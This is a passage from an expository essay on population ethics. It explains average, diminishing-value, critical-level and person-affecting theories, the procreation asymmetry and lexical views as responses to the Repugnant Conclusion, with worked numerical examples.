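The value of a population on this theory is

V = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) ÷ n.

Making Z larger does nothing to its average, so it can never overtake A.

Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for the average view. He asked which society a self-interested person would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone in it. Her expected welfare in each society is its average welfare, so she would choose the society with the highest average. However, the argument assumes that she will exist whichever society she picks. If a larger population gave her a better chance of existing, she would have a reason to care about its size too.

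Suppose that ten people live at welfare level 100 and that adding others would not affect them. Adding one person at −50 brings the total to 950 and the average to about 86. Adding ten people at 20 brings the total to 1,200 but lowers the average to 60. Average utilitarianism implies that it is better to add the one person whose life is full of suffering than the ten whose lives are worth living. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, gave the name Sadistic Conclusion to the claim that it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare, when neither addition affects anyone else.

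Average utilitarianism can rank adding one terrible life above adding many good ones, even when the good lives are superb. In a world of 10,000 people at welfare level 100, adding another 10,000 at level 99 would lower the average to 99.5. Adding one person at −50 would lower it only to about 99.99.

An average utilitarian can reply that the name is unfair, because the theory treats adding the terrible life as bad and adding the larger group as worse. This is true, but the critic can still ask why it is bad at all to add people at a welfare level of 99 when everyone else is at 100. Greaves describes the difficulty in *Population axiology*, where she notes that the newcomers are, if anything, glad to be alive and that they hurt nobody.

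The theory has further problems when everyone's life is bad. Parfit pointed out that average utilitarianism ranks a world of millions of people in severe torture above a world with only one person, whose constant torture is slightly worse. In another of his cases, Hell Three, most people have lives much worse than nothing because sadistic tyrants make them suffer. The tyrants truthfully promise that any children these people have will suffer slightly less than their parents. On the average view, having the children would be an improvement.

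Parfit also objected that the average view makes the lives of people long dead relevant to whether to have a child. Suppose a couple's child would have a welfare of 50. The child raises the average if the average over everyone else who ever lives is 40, and lowers it if that average is 60. The child's effect therefore depends partly on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Parfit thought it absurd that research in Egyptology could bear on the couple's decision.

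This objection relies on a principle called separability. A theory is separable if its ranking of two outcomes never depends on people who exist in both and are equally well off in both. Total utilitarianism is separable, because these people add the same amount to both sums, but average utilitarianism isn't. A defender could count only present and future people, which would make the Egyptians irrelevant, but the average would still include strangers on the other side of the world, people born thousands of years from now, and anyone on other planets.

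The unaffected people can even bring back something like the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose N people have an average welfare of b, and we add m people with an average of w. The overall average changes by m(w − b) ÷ (N + m). When N is far larger than m, this is very close to m(w − b) ÷ N. Since N is the same for every addition, the best addition is roughly the one with the largest m(w − b), which is the critical-level formula with b as the critical level. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that a wide range of theories that are not simple sums behave like some simple sum in this way once the unaffected population is large enough.

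If b, the average welfare of everyone else who ever lives, is close to zero, average utilitarianism ranks additions much as total utilitarianism does. For example, suppose a million people have lives at exactly zero. Adding 100 people at level 100 raises the average to about 0.010, while adding 200,000 people at level 0.1 raises it to about 0.017. The average view thus favours adding the 200,000 drab lives. Average utilitarianism is certain to rank A above Z only when nobody else ever lives.

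### Diminishing-value theories

*Value and population size* (Hurka 1983) starts from the idea that an extra person adds more value when the population is small than when it is large. On such a view, Noah had a much stronger reason to have children after the Flood than anyone has today. Hurka's theory resembles total utilitarianism when there are few people and average utilitarianism when there are many.

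The value of a population is V = f(n) × average. If f(n) were simply n, this would be total utilitarianism, and if f(n) were the same for every n, it would be average utilitarianism. Ng proposed a precise function in between:

f(n) = 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹, where k is between 0 and 1.

With k = 0.9, the first person adds 1 to f(n), the second adds 0.9 and the third adds 0.81. These amounts shrink fast enough that their sum approaches 10 but never reaches it. In general the limit is 1 ÷ (1 − k), so a k closer to 1 gives a higher limit.

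The limit keeps Z below A. If everyone in Z is at 0.1, its value is less than 0.1 times the limit, no matter how many people it contains. A slowly growing function without a limit would not be enough. If f(n) were the square root of n, each additional person would still count for less than the one before, but Z would overtake A at 10¹⁶ people. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022) note in *Revisiting variable-value population principles* that these theories avoid the Repugnant Conclusion if and only if f has an upper bound.

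Because f depends on the whole population, these theories are not separable either. Suppose k is 0.9 and the choice is between creating two people at level 60 and one person at level 100. If nobody else exists, creating two has a value of 1.9 × 60 = 114 and creating one has a value of 100, so creating two is better. If there are also fifty unaffected people at level 80, the values become about 789 and 800, so creating one is better, even if the fifty live in another galaxy and never learn about the choice.

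Diminishing-value theories also imply the Sadistic Conclusion. In Arrhenius's example, k is 0.9 and one person lives at level 100. Adding two people at +1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94. The result also holds for large populations. When n is large enough for f(n) to be near its limit, adding people hardly changes f(n), so only the average matters and the examples against average utilitarianism also apply.

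Bossert and colleagues considered every theory that ranks perfectly equal populations by f(n) × (welfare − γ), where f never falls as the population size n rises and γ is a fixed reference level. Setting γ at zero gives the theories of Hurka and Ng, and setting γ at the critical level c with f(n) = n gives critical-level utilitarianism. Bossert and colleagues proved that any of these theories implies the Sadistic Conclusion if it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and meets one further condition, which is roughly that when enough people at a single welfare level join a small group, differences within that group eventually stop mattering.

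Sider's *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?* (1991) had avoided part of the problem by dropping that condition. It was a reply to *The diminishing marginal value of happy people* (1987), in which Hudson argued that Hurka's compromise was no improvement on the total and average views. Sider's formula orders the people with lives worth living from best off to worst off and gives each one less weight than the one before. It treats lives below zero separately, starting with the worst. On this formula, adding a life worth living never lowers a population's value, and a huge number of drab lives still has a limited value.

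The formula's drawback is that it gives the most weight to the best off. Suppose the weights are 1 for the better-off person and ½ for the other. Two people at 100 and 20 have a value of 100 + 10 = 110. If both were at 70, the value would be 70 + 35 = 105. The theory therefore ranks the equal outcome as worse, although its total is higher by 20. This violates Huemer's Non-anti-egalitarianism principle, which few people want to give up. Sider offered the theory to show that diminishing value and mere addition are compatible, but did not recommend it.

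Ng admitted that his own theory sometimes makes mere addition bad, but argued that with k close to 1 this would not happen in the most compelling cases, where the newcomers are not much worse off than everyone else and the population is not yet very large. Arrhenius points out that a k close to 1 also makes the theory behave more like total utilitarianism.

In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson (2024) assumed a very weak version of the mere addition principle, along with plausible facts about how many people ever live and how well off they are. Under these assumptions, two leading diminishing-value theories must be nearly the same as total utilitarianism, with implications that should trouble anyone who rejects total utilitarianism only because of the Repugnant Conclusion.

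A rough calculation with Ng's function illustrates the problem. Suppose that 100 billion people ever live, and that adding one more person with half the average welfare would not make things worse. Then the limit of f(n) must be at least about 80 billion, which makes f(n) nearly equal to n for populations in the millions. As a result, the theory ranks ten million people at level 100 below about eleven billion people at 0.1. It still ranks ten billion people at 100 above any Z, but it is hard to see why someone horrified by Z would be satisfied with that.

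Diminishing value is also less attractive for bad lives. On Ng's formula with k = 0.9, a hundred people at −100 have a total value of about −1,000. Adding a hundred people at −90 changes this to about −950, so creating a hundred more miserable people counts as an improvement. A defender could avoid this by counting each bad life in full and applying the limit only to good lives, but then a good world can become bad just by growing. Suppose a population has a million very happy people and one person at −100, and the happy lives together can never be worth more than 1 trillion. As the population grows in the same proportions, the value of the happy lives approaches that limit while the suffering keeps adding up. Once there are more than ten billion people at −100, the world is bad overall, even though there are still a million happy people for each of them. Parfit called a conclusion of this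 kind the Absurd Conclusion.

### Critical-level utilitarianism

Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson introduced critical-level utilitarianism in 1984 and later developed it with Walter Bossert. Its formula is

V = (u₁ − c) + (u₂ − c) + … + (uₙ − c) = Σ (uᵢ − c).

If the critical level c is 10, a life at 100 adds 90 to the value of a population, while a life at 0.1 subtracts 9.9, even though it is worth living. Each additional person in Z therefore lowers Z's value, so Z is worse than A however many people it contains.

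Unlike the average and diminishing-value views, critical-level utilitarianism is separable. Apart from any effects on other people, a couple deciding whether to have a child need only know whether the child's welfare would be above the critical level, c. Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, formalised this advantage as an axiom, independence of the utilities of the dead, and used it to characterise a family of critical-level rules, some of which give extra weight to the worse off. Someone who agrees with Parfit that Egyptology is irrelevant to the couple's decision therefore has a reason to prefer critical-level utilitarianism to the other two theories. Total utilitarianism has the same advantage, because it is the special case in which c is zero.

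Critical-level theory still implies the Sadistic Conclusion. With a critical level of 10, seven extra lives at +1 count as 7 × (1 − 10) = −63, while one extra life at −50 counts as −50 − 10 = −60, so adding the life of suffering is better. Arrhenius derives an even stronger version. Ten billion people at −100 together count as −1.1 trillion. A life at +9 counts as −1, so a population of 1.2 trillion people at +9 is worse, although everyone in it has a life worth living.

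Critical-level utilitarianism can also count a change as bad when everybody gains. Arrhenius describes a childless population that could have children who would be better off than the adults are now. Having them would raise the adults to the same level. With c = 10, ten adults at level 2 have a value of −80. If they have ninety children and all hundred people end up at level 8, the value is −200. Total and average welfare are both higher, nobody is worse off than anyone was before, and everyone is equal, yet the theory ranks the change as a loss. This ranking violates the Benign Addition Principle, which Huemer's proof needs, so the theory avoids the proof.

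Defenders answer the charge of sadism by arguing that if adding people at +1 is even slightly bad, and bad things add up, then adding enough such people must be worse than adding one person at −50. The Sadistic Conclusion then follows from a judgement about lives at +1 and ordinary addition, and involves no approval of suffering. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson hold that if we must choose between the Repugnant Conclusion and the principle that mere addition is never bad, we should give up the principle. But the reply to the charge of sadism will persuade only people who already think that adding lives at +1 is bad.

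*The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2001) defends a positive critical level and also examines "restricted" theories. These avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and never rank a population in which every life is worth living below one in which every life is worse than nothing. They therefore avoid the stronger version of the Sadistic Conclusion, but they still imply the ordinary version. They are also not separable, so adopting one would mean giving up the main advantage of critical-level theories over average theories to escape only part of the objection.

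Z is no longer better than A, but a large enough population of people just above c still is. With c = 10, each person at 10.1 adds 0.1 to the value, so more than nine trillion of them are better than the ten billion people in A. Greaves calls this the Weak Repugnant Conclusion. How bad it is depends on where c is set. If c is high enough, lives just above it are quite good, and it is easier to believe that a vast number of them could be better than A.

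But raising c makes the Sadistic Conclusion worse. With c = 50, a life at 40 is well worth living but counts as −10. Adding eleven such people would count as −110, so it would be worse than adding one person at −50, which would count as −100. The critical level has to be high enough to make the Weak Repugnant Conclusion acceptable and low enough that creating happy people doesn't count as bad, and there may be no such level.

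Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, argues that every choice of the critical level c has implausible results. Suppose a life is just above c, and that the same life with one gumdrop's less pleasure and one hangnail's more pain would be just below it. Enough lives of the first kind are better than any population of wonderful lives, while enough of the second kind are worse than any population of awful lives. A gumdrop and a hangnail seem too trivial to make this much difference. Total utilitarianism has the same problem at zero, but at least zero is where lives stop being good for the people who live them.

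### Ranges of critical levels

Many people think that adding someone is neither good nor bad at most ordinary levels of welfare, not just at a single level. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this the intuition of neutrality and gives the example of road safety. Many of the people saved by safer roads go on to have children and later descendants. Economists who estimate the value of road safety count the benefit to the people saved but almost never the welfare of these descendants. Broome thinks they ignore it because they assume that extra lives are neutral.

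He then shows that "neutral" cannot mean "equally good". Suppose that any life from 0 to 20 is neutral to add. Outcome A has four people, outcome B has the same four plus a fifth person at 15, and outcome C has the same four plus that fifth person at 5. If adding a neutral life left things equally good, B and C would each be as good as A, and so as good as each other. But B is better than C, because it is better for the fifth person and the same for everyone else.

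One response is that B and C are each incomparable with A. An outcome with an extra person in the neutral range is then neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the outcome without that person. Theories of this kind use a range of critical levels instead of one. One population is at least as good as another only if its critical-level value is at least as high for every c in the range. If different values of c give opposite rankings, the populations are incomparable.

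Thornley compares one person at level 5 with three people at level 2. If the critical level c is 0, the totals are 5 and 6, so the larger population is better. If c is 4, the totals are 1 and −6, so the smaller one is better. A theory whose range includes both 0 and 4 therefore ranks neither population above the other. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga show in *The structure of critical sets* that, under some plausible conditions, the neutral levels must form an unbroken interval, with no level in the middle at which adding a person is good or bad.

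In Broome's own, slightly different theory, there is one critical level, but its location is vague, much as it is vague how many hairs someone must lose to become bald. According to Bykvist (2007), Broome puts this level above the point at which a life is neutral for the person who lives it. For any precise way of drawing the line, adding a person above it is good and adding a person below it is bad. Broome therefore rejects the intuition of neutrality, though his theory explains some of its appeal, because for a wide range of lives it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that adding them makes the world better.

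A range of critical levels offers a new answer to the Mere Addition Paradox. In the earlier example, A has 100 people at 100, A+ adds 100 people at 40, and B has 200 people at 75. If the range runs from 0 to 60, A+ is incomparable with A because 40 is inside the range, and B is better than A+ for every critical level c in the range. But B is incomparable with A, because it is better if c is below 50 and worse if c is above 50. On this theory, then, A+ is not worse than A and B is better than A+, but B is not better than A. Repeating the steps never makes Z better than A.

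However, this does not make A better than Z either. If the range includes zero, a large enough Z is better than A when c is 0 and worse when c is 60, so the two are incomparable. Starting the range at 1 would make A better than any Z at 0.1 for every c, but lives at 0.1 would then fall below the whole range. Adding them would be definitely bad, and adding enough of them would be worse than adding any given population in torment. The range has to reach down to the neutral level to avoid this Sadistic Conclusion, so a theory that avoids it cannot rank a large enough Z below A.

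Even when the range includes zero, the theory only partly avoids the sadistic conclusion. Suppose the range is 0 to 20, and compare adding four people at +1 with adding one person at −50. If c is 0, the four people count as +4 and the suffering person as −50. If c is 20, the four people count as −76 and the suffering person as −70. Because the order depends on c, the theory ranks neither addition as better, although most people think it obvious that adding the happy people would be better.

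Incomparability also creates a problem that Broome calls greediness, in which a supposedly neutral life cancels out a definite harm. Suppose that an existing person loses 5 points of welfare and a new person is born with a welfare of 12. The loss is bad and the new life is supposed to be neutral, so the whole change should be bad. But with a neutral range from 0 to 20, the change counts as +7 if c is 0 and −13 if c is 20, so it is not worse than leaving things as they were. Global warming raises the same problem, because it will kill many people and also affect how many people are ever born. If the effect on population size is large enough and falls in the neutral range, the theory no longer implies that global warming makes the world worse.

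A vague critical level causes much the same problem, since it would be indeterminate whether the change is for the worse. Broome nonetheless prefers vagueness to incomparability. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, defends incomparability, which he takes to hold between two outcomes when it is permissible to prefer either. He argues that greediness is an acceptable feature of neutrality and that vagueness does not rule out incomparability. Qizilbash, in *On Parity and The Intuition of Neutrality*, defends the intuition of neutrality by appealing to parity, a relation between two things that are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good.

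These explanations respond to Arrhenius's earlier complaint about incomparability in general. If only welfare matters, and we can compare the welfare of different people, it is unclear why a population with very high welfare should be incomparable with one whose welfare is very low. Rabinowicz can answer that people may reasonably differ about how much creating extra lives matters. But many critics of total utilitarianism do not think it would be reasonable to prefer Z.

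More recent proposals change where the incomparability comes from. *Population ethics with thresholds*, by Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, builds incomplete rankings from critical-level values and thresholds for how far ahead one population must be to rank as better than another. Thornley abandons the critical range. He observes that there is often no precise truth about how much of a good thing would make up for a bad one, such as how much pleasure is worth a given pain. (Parfit also appealed to imprecision, but used it to defend a limit on what numbers can outweigh.) Lives that mix good and bad can then be incomparable, as can populations of the same size. Critical ranges do not explain this incomparability without further assumptions. Thornley argues that his view avoids every form of the Sadistic Conclusion and the most worrying cases of repugnance and greediness. It does so by leaving some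 comparisons between populations unsettled, including some that total utilitarianism settles by adding up welfare.

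## Theories on which adding good lives does not make things better

Total utilitarianism and the formulas that modify it start by giving each population a value. Person-affecting views instead hold that an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. Suppose a couple has a child whose life is well worth living, and this makes no difference to anyone else. It is hard to say that the child is better off than she would otherwise have been, because otherwise she would not have existed. If her existence is better for nobody, then on these views it does not make the outcome better.

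In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) used this idea to defend utilitarianism. Critics had objected that utilitarians must want people to have as many children as possible, provided the children's happiness would exceed their misery. He replied that the classical principle requires that whoever exists be as happy as possible, but does not specify how many people there should be. He later summed this up by writing that utilitarianism committed one only to making people happy, and not to making happy people.

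He illustrated it with an imaginary country, Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise. A city of extremely happy Martians is going to join the country. The average will go up, but no Fervian will be any happier. Narveson thought that counting a happy baby as an increase in the general happiness involves the same trick. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart had written that he preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one with a million equally happy beings. Narveson considered this preference a matter of taste, not morality, and thought the same about preferring a universe with people in it to an empty one.

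This view rejects the first step of the spectrum argument, which says that a hundred billion people at level 95 are better than ten billion at level 100. On this view, the extra people do not make the outcome better, and if the ten billion exist in both outcomes, each of them is 5 points worse off in the larger population.

The Mere Addition Paradox is harder for person-affecting views to handle. In the earlier example, A has 100 people at 100, A+ adds 100 people at 40, and B has all 200 at 75. One person-affecting view compares two outcomes by adding up the gains and losses of the people who exist in both. On this view, A+ is not worse than A, because nobody loses. B is better than A+, because 100 people gain 35 points each and the other 100 lose 25. But B is worse than A, because the original 100 lose 25 points each and the others do not exist in A. The view therefore accepts all three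 beliefs that Parfit found inconsistent, which it can do only by giving up transitivity.

### The procreation asymmetry

Most people who are drawn to such views also think it would be wrong to have a child whose life would be nothing but suffering. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, defends both judgements as the procreation asymmetry. According to this asymmetry, we have a strong moral reason not to have a child if we can foresee that the child's life would be worse than nothing, but foreseeing that the life would be good does not alone give us a moral reason to have the child.

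That is a claim about reasons, while the Repugnant Conclusion is about which outcome is better. The philosopher Michael Tooley accepted the asymmetry about reasons but held that a new happy life still makes the world better, so his view does not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Frick thinks this combination is untenable because, if one option would make the world better than another, we must have some reason to choose it, even if other reasons outweigh that one. So if we have no reason to create a happy person, creating her does not make the world better. He therefore defends a second asymmetry, about value, on which a miserable life makes the world worse but a happy one does not make it better.

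Narveson explained the asymmetry by the logical form of duties. A duty to relieve suffering applies to each person who suffers, so a couple break it if they have a child knowing that she will always be in pain, but they cannot break it toward a child they never have. He noticed, however, that this reasoning could have unacceptable implications. If we also had a duty to make everyone as happy as possible, we would break it by having any child who we knew would be less happy than possible, as a great many children would be. He concluded that there is no such duty.

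Frick lists two challenges that any defence of the asymmetry must meet. The first is to explain why we have reasons to benefit existing people, for instance by saving their lives, but not to benefit possible people by giving them lives worth living. The second is to explain why the badness of a life for the person who would live it counts against creating her, while its goodness does not count in favour. Jeff McMahan, who gave the asymmetry its name, pointed out that a life can be good for a person because the good things in it outweigh the bad, even if it is not better for her than never existing. The claim that existence cannot be better for someone than non-existence is therefore not enough to meet these challenges.

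In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel explores the view that a miserable life is worse for a person than never existing, but a happy life is not better for her than never existing. He tries to explain how this could be true by treating some of the things that make a life good as conditional goods, an idea he first applies to the harm of early death.

Taken literally, the asymmetry about value makes it hard to welcome a next generation. Suppose that generation would contain a billion wonderful lives and a thousand that are worse than nothing. On this view, only the thousand bad lives affect how good the outcome is, so it would be better for humanity to end. On a weaker version, good lives can cancel out bad ones but add no value beyond that. Frick denies that the asymmetry makes having children wrong and argues that it is compatible with moral concern for humanity's long-term survival.

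### The non-identity problem

The best-known difficulty for person-affecting views is the Non-Identity Problem. Parfit's policy of depletion lowers the quality of life in later centuries but is worse for nobody who lives then, because different people would have existed without it. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* describes a carbon policy that would be slightly worse for each of the eight billion people now alive, but under which the trillions of people living two or more centuries from now would have much higher welfare. Those trillions would also not have existed without the policy. If we compare the outcomes only for people who exist in both, the policy is worse for everyone now alive and better for no one.

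Frick discusses a smaller case, in which a woman has decided to have a child. Depending on when she conceives, she will have either X, whose life will be moderately happy, or Y, a different child whose life will be very happy. She would lose nothing by waiting to have Y. Almost everyone thinks she has a strong reason to have Y. They would say much the same about a woman who is already pregnant and can use a simple treatment to make her child very happy instead of moderately happy. Refusing the treatment is worse for a particular child, but having X is worse for nobody, because X could not have had a better life by being Y.

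Several philosophers have tried to capture the asymmetry by restricting whose welfare counts. Frick argues that each restriction fails in this case.

| View | Whose welfare counts | Reason not to create a miserable child | Reason to have Y instead of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | people alive now | no | no |
| Actualism | people who ever live, given what the agent in fact does | yes | no |
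| Asymmetrical necessitarianism | for suffering, everyone; for happiness, only people who will exist whatever the agent does | yes | no |

None of these views gives a reason to create a happy child. (Singer's "prior existence" view, like necessitarianism, focuses on those who will exist anyway.) But any rule that excludes the happiness of a child who might never exist also excludes the extra happiness of Y.

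Actualism can also imply that whatever an agent does is wrong. Suppose she must create either J, who will suffer agony for 25 years, or K, who will suffer it for 50. If she creates J, J is actual and K is not, so only J's suffering counts and she should have created K. By the same reasoning, if she creates K, she should have created J. Actualism therefore rules out the obvious answer, that she should create J because J will suffer less.

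One can also accept the result. Melinda Roberts holds that everyone's losses matter, but only in outcomes where the person who suffers the loss exists. Y loses a very happy life only in an outcome where Y never exists, so that loss doesn't matter. Roberts doubts that it is wrong to have the less happy child when this is no worse for anyone else. Her view is consistent, but it gives us little reason to adopt Pummer's carbon policy, even though the difference in welfare there affects trillions of lives.

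### Frick's conditional reasons

Frick thinks these views ask the wrong question. They change whose welfare counts, when they should change how it counts. Total utilitarians treat welfare as something to promote, so that if it is good for people to have more of it, it is also good to create more people who have it. Other values do not work this way. We have reasons to treat people justly, but no reason to create new people so that they can treat one another justly. We should keep our promises, but the fact that we could keep a promise is no reason to make it. (Narveson had already used the example of promises in 1967.)

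His argument for the happy half of the asymmetry starts from the claim that people's welfare matters because the people themselves matter. A person matters because of properties she has, such as the ability to have reasons and choose ends, and someone who never exists has no properties. So if a couple stays childless, there is nobody whose missing happiness is a matter of moral concern. But if we had a reason to create a happy child, failing to do so would be a matter of moral concern, so we have no such reason.

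For the miserable half, he relies on a conditional reason to (if I create a new person, make it the case that her life is at least worth living). The brackets show that the reason is to make the whole conditional true. I can do that either by creating nobody or by creating someone with a life worth living. Neither option has priority, so there is no reason to create the happy child. If the child's life is bound to be miserable, the only way to comply is not to create her. Similarly, if I know that I will be unable to walk someone's dog tomorrow, I have a reason not to promise to do it.

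Without the brackets, the principle would be that if I create a person, I then have a reason to give her a life worth living. I would have this reason only once I had created her, which is too late for it to count against creating her.

To deal with X and Y, Frick adds the Selection Requirement: if I am going to create someone, I have a reason to create the person who will be happier. This is a reason to choose Y over X, but not a reason for or against choosing Y over no child. He supports the requirement by arguing that we have reason to want the life of anyone who exists to go as well as possible in absolute terms. If X exists with a mediocre life, there is something to regret for X's sake, even though X could not have had a better life. Having Y instead of X brings the world closer to how we should want it to be.

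This step seems less secure than the rest. Every possible life falls short of some happier one, so there would be something to regret about every child, and it is not obvious why that regret would be a reason to have Y rather than X without also being a reason to have neither. Frick answers that the reason applies only if we assume the woman will have a child. That assumption gives the right verdict, but a critic may suspect that he chose it for that purpose.

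Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, published a version of this defence that has attracted several replies. Aaron (2022) rejects the analogies with promises and similar cases. He also denies that understanding beneficence as acting for people's sake implies that there is no reason to create happy people. *Against Conditional Beneficence* argues that Frick conflates two distinctions when he contrasts reasons that concern states of affairs with reasons that concern people. What Parfit called the Wide Total Principle shows why the difference matters. It holds that we should give people the greatest sum of benefits, and that giving someone a good life benefits her. Someone who accepts it can agree that welfare matters because people do, and still think that we have a reason to create happy people for their own sake.

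Aaron (2023) offers his own joint explanation of the two judgements in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*. In *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Bykvist and Campbell (2025) examine whether the bracketed conditional, with two rules of inference, explains both halves of the asymmetry. They consider this account more plausible than previous ones.

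### Broome's argument against neutrality

An account of our reasons still has to fit with a ranking of outcomes, and Broome's argument that neutral cannot mean "equally good" applies to that ranking. If adding a woman at level 5 and adding her at level 10 were both exactly as good as not adding her, they would be as good as each other, but level 10 is better for her.

The asymmetry implies only that a good life does not make the world better, so a defender might say that it makes the world slightly worse. Frick shows that on this view, if a happier life is always possible, creating anyone makes the world worse, however happy they are. Having a child at level 100 is better than having one at 90, so if having no child is at least as good as having one at 100, it is better than having one at 90. But a life at 110 is also possible, and if having no child is at least as good as that, it is better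 than having a child at 100. The same reasoning applies at every higher level.

This result requires two assumptions. The first is that, of any two outcomes, either one is better or they are exactly equally good. The second is that an outcome's value depends only on what it contains, not on what else the agent could have done.

Theories with a range of critical levels reject the first assumption by treating some outcomes as incomparable. Frick finds this poorly motivated when it rests only on a difference in numbers. It makes sense that Shakespeare and Bach are only roughly comparable as artists, because literature and music are different, but a population of four is not a different kind of thing from a population of three. And if a difference in numbers were enough to make outcomes incomparable, adding a miserable person might not make the world worse either. A defender can limit incomparability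 to the addition of good lives, but then has to explain why adding miserable lives is different.

He also thinks that incomparability gives the wrong verdict on A and B in the Mere Addition Paradox. We can get from A to B by first lowering the welfare of the original 100 people from 100 to 75, which is clearly worse, and then adding 100 people at 75, which according to the asymmetry does not make things better. So B should be worse than A. This argument is intuitively strong and close to Broome's complaint about greediness, but it does not refute incomparability. If B is incomparable with the outcome before the addition, it can also be incomparable with A, even though that earlier outcome is worse than A.

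Frick prefers to give up the second assumption. He builds on T. M. Scanlon's view that to call something good is to say that it has other features that give us reasons to respond to it in certain ways. For example, a good painting's colours and technique give us reasons to admire it, and its goodness is not an additional reason. Frick proposes that facts about which outcome is better likewise depend on our reasons for choosing one over another. Since those reasons can depend on which options are available, the ranking of outcomes can too.

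In Broome's case, this idea lets us say that adding the woman at level 5 is as good as not adding her when these are the only options, but is the worse choice when level 10 is also available. So the comparisons that produce the contradiction never all hold for the same set of options. Frick uses the idea to argue that there is a sense in which all three beliefs in the Mere Addition Paradox are true, and he thinks this does not seriously threaten transitivity.

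Parfit objected that whether A+ is worse than A cannot depend on whether a third outcome was possible. He seems right if goodness is simply a feature of outcomes. But if an outcome's goodness is a summary of the reasons for choosing it, the dependence is less strange, since few people would deny that it can be wrong to give someone 5 when one could as easily have given her 10.

A practical problem also arises when the options come one at a time. In Huemer's example, A has a million people at welfare level 100. A+ raises them to 101 and adds 99 million people at 1, and Z puts all 100 million at 3. An agent who can choose only between A and A+ has a good reason to pick A+, because everyone who already exists gains. Suppose that Z then becomes available. The newcomers now exist, and moving to Z would give them 198 million points in total, while the original million would lose 98 million. So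 a view that adds gains and losses favors Z. Yet in a direct choice between A and Z, the same view would have favored A, because the original million would lose 97 points each and nobody would gain. An agent who foresees this can refuse A+, but she then turns down a benefit to every existing person to avoid a later choice that would be an improvement according to her own view.

### When A and Z contain different people

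So far Z has included everyone in A, but Parfit's definition doesn't require this. Let A be ten billion people at welfare level 100 and Z be 20 trillion at 0.1. If the ten billion also exist in Z, each of them loses 99.9 points, and on a person-affecting view Z is worse than A. If none of them exist in Z, nobody in Z would have been better off in A, because nobody in Z would have existed in A.

Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* that on a person-affecting approach, the large population (Z) may be at least as good as the small one (A). If a life barely worth living is the best life available to each person in Z, there may be no reason to prefer A.

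A view that compares outcomes only for people who exist in both does not imply the Repugnant Conclusion, which is strictly the claim that Z is better than A. But it also does not rank A above Z, and most opponents of the conclusion want a view that does. Frick finds the claim that Z is not worse than A just as unacceptable as the Repugnant Conclusion itself. The Wide Total Principle, like total utilitarianism, implies that Z is better. It counts each life as a benefit to the person who lives it, so Z provides 2 trillion points of benefit and A only 1 trillion.

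How the narrower view ranks A and Z also depends on who exists, in a way that seems arbitrary. If a single member of A also exists in Z, then Z is worse for her and better for nobody, so the view ranks A higher. Her loss is the only reason for this ranking, and the other 9,999,999,999 very happy lives in A make no difference. Someone who recoils from Z is presumably reacting to how everyone in it lives, whoever they are.

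The Selection Requirement compares one possible person with another, so to apply it to A and Z we need a version for groups of different sizes. If we are going to create one population or the other, we could choose the one with the higher average welfare, which is A, or the one with the higher total, which is Z. A defender of the asymmetry has some reason to use the average. Under the average rule, we should create one person at welfare 100 rather than ten billion at 99. This looks absurd to a total utilitarian, but someone who sees no reason to create happy people need not regret that the ten billion are never created.

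## Limits on trading quality of life for numbers

Someone can agree that every life worth living makes the world better and still deny that any number of drab lives would be better than population A. On such a view, each person added to Z improves it by the same amount, yet Z never becomes better than A. Philosophers call such views lexical, after the order of words in a dictionary, where "azure" comes before "baa" because the first letter takes priority over later ones. One good is lexically superior to another if enough of the first is better than any amount of the second.

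### The best things in life

Many people already judge their own lives this way. In 1986, Parfit imagined choosing between a Century of Ecstasy, another hundred years of extremely high quality, and a Drab Eternity of muzak and potatoes. Each day of the Drab Eternity would have the same small value for him, so on a single scale its total value must eventually exceed that of the century. Parfit still believed the century would give him the better life.

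Crisp (1997) describes a similar choice in a guidebook to John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism*. A soul in heaven can have the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster. Haydn writes wonderful music, enjoys success and good company, and dies at 77. The oyster feels only mild pleasure, like that of someone floating very drunk in a warm bath, but the pleasure never fades and the oyster can live as long as the soul likes. Jeremy Bentham held that the value of a pleasure depends on its intensity and duration, so on his account a long enough oyster life is better than Haydn's. Many people think that no oyster life would be better, however long it was. Mill tried to accommodate this view by arguing that people who know both higher and lower pleasures would not give up the higher for any quantity of the lower.

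McTaggart sided with Bentham. *Totalism without Repugnance* (Nebel, 2022) recounts that he compared a million years of knowledge, virtue and love with an "oyster-like" life, and concluded that the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough. He expected certain moralists to find this conclusion repugnant.

Nebel thinks that whatever is wrong with McTaggart's conclusion is probably also wrong with the Repugnant Conclusion. He points out that few people mind the claim that enough very short oyster-like lives would be better than a given number of very long ones. So people seem to object to the loss of the richer goods rather than to large numbers of small lives. The two cases differ, however, because in Haydn's case one person gets either the better or the worse life, while nobody in Z has given up a life in A.

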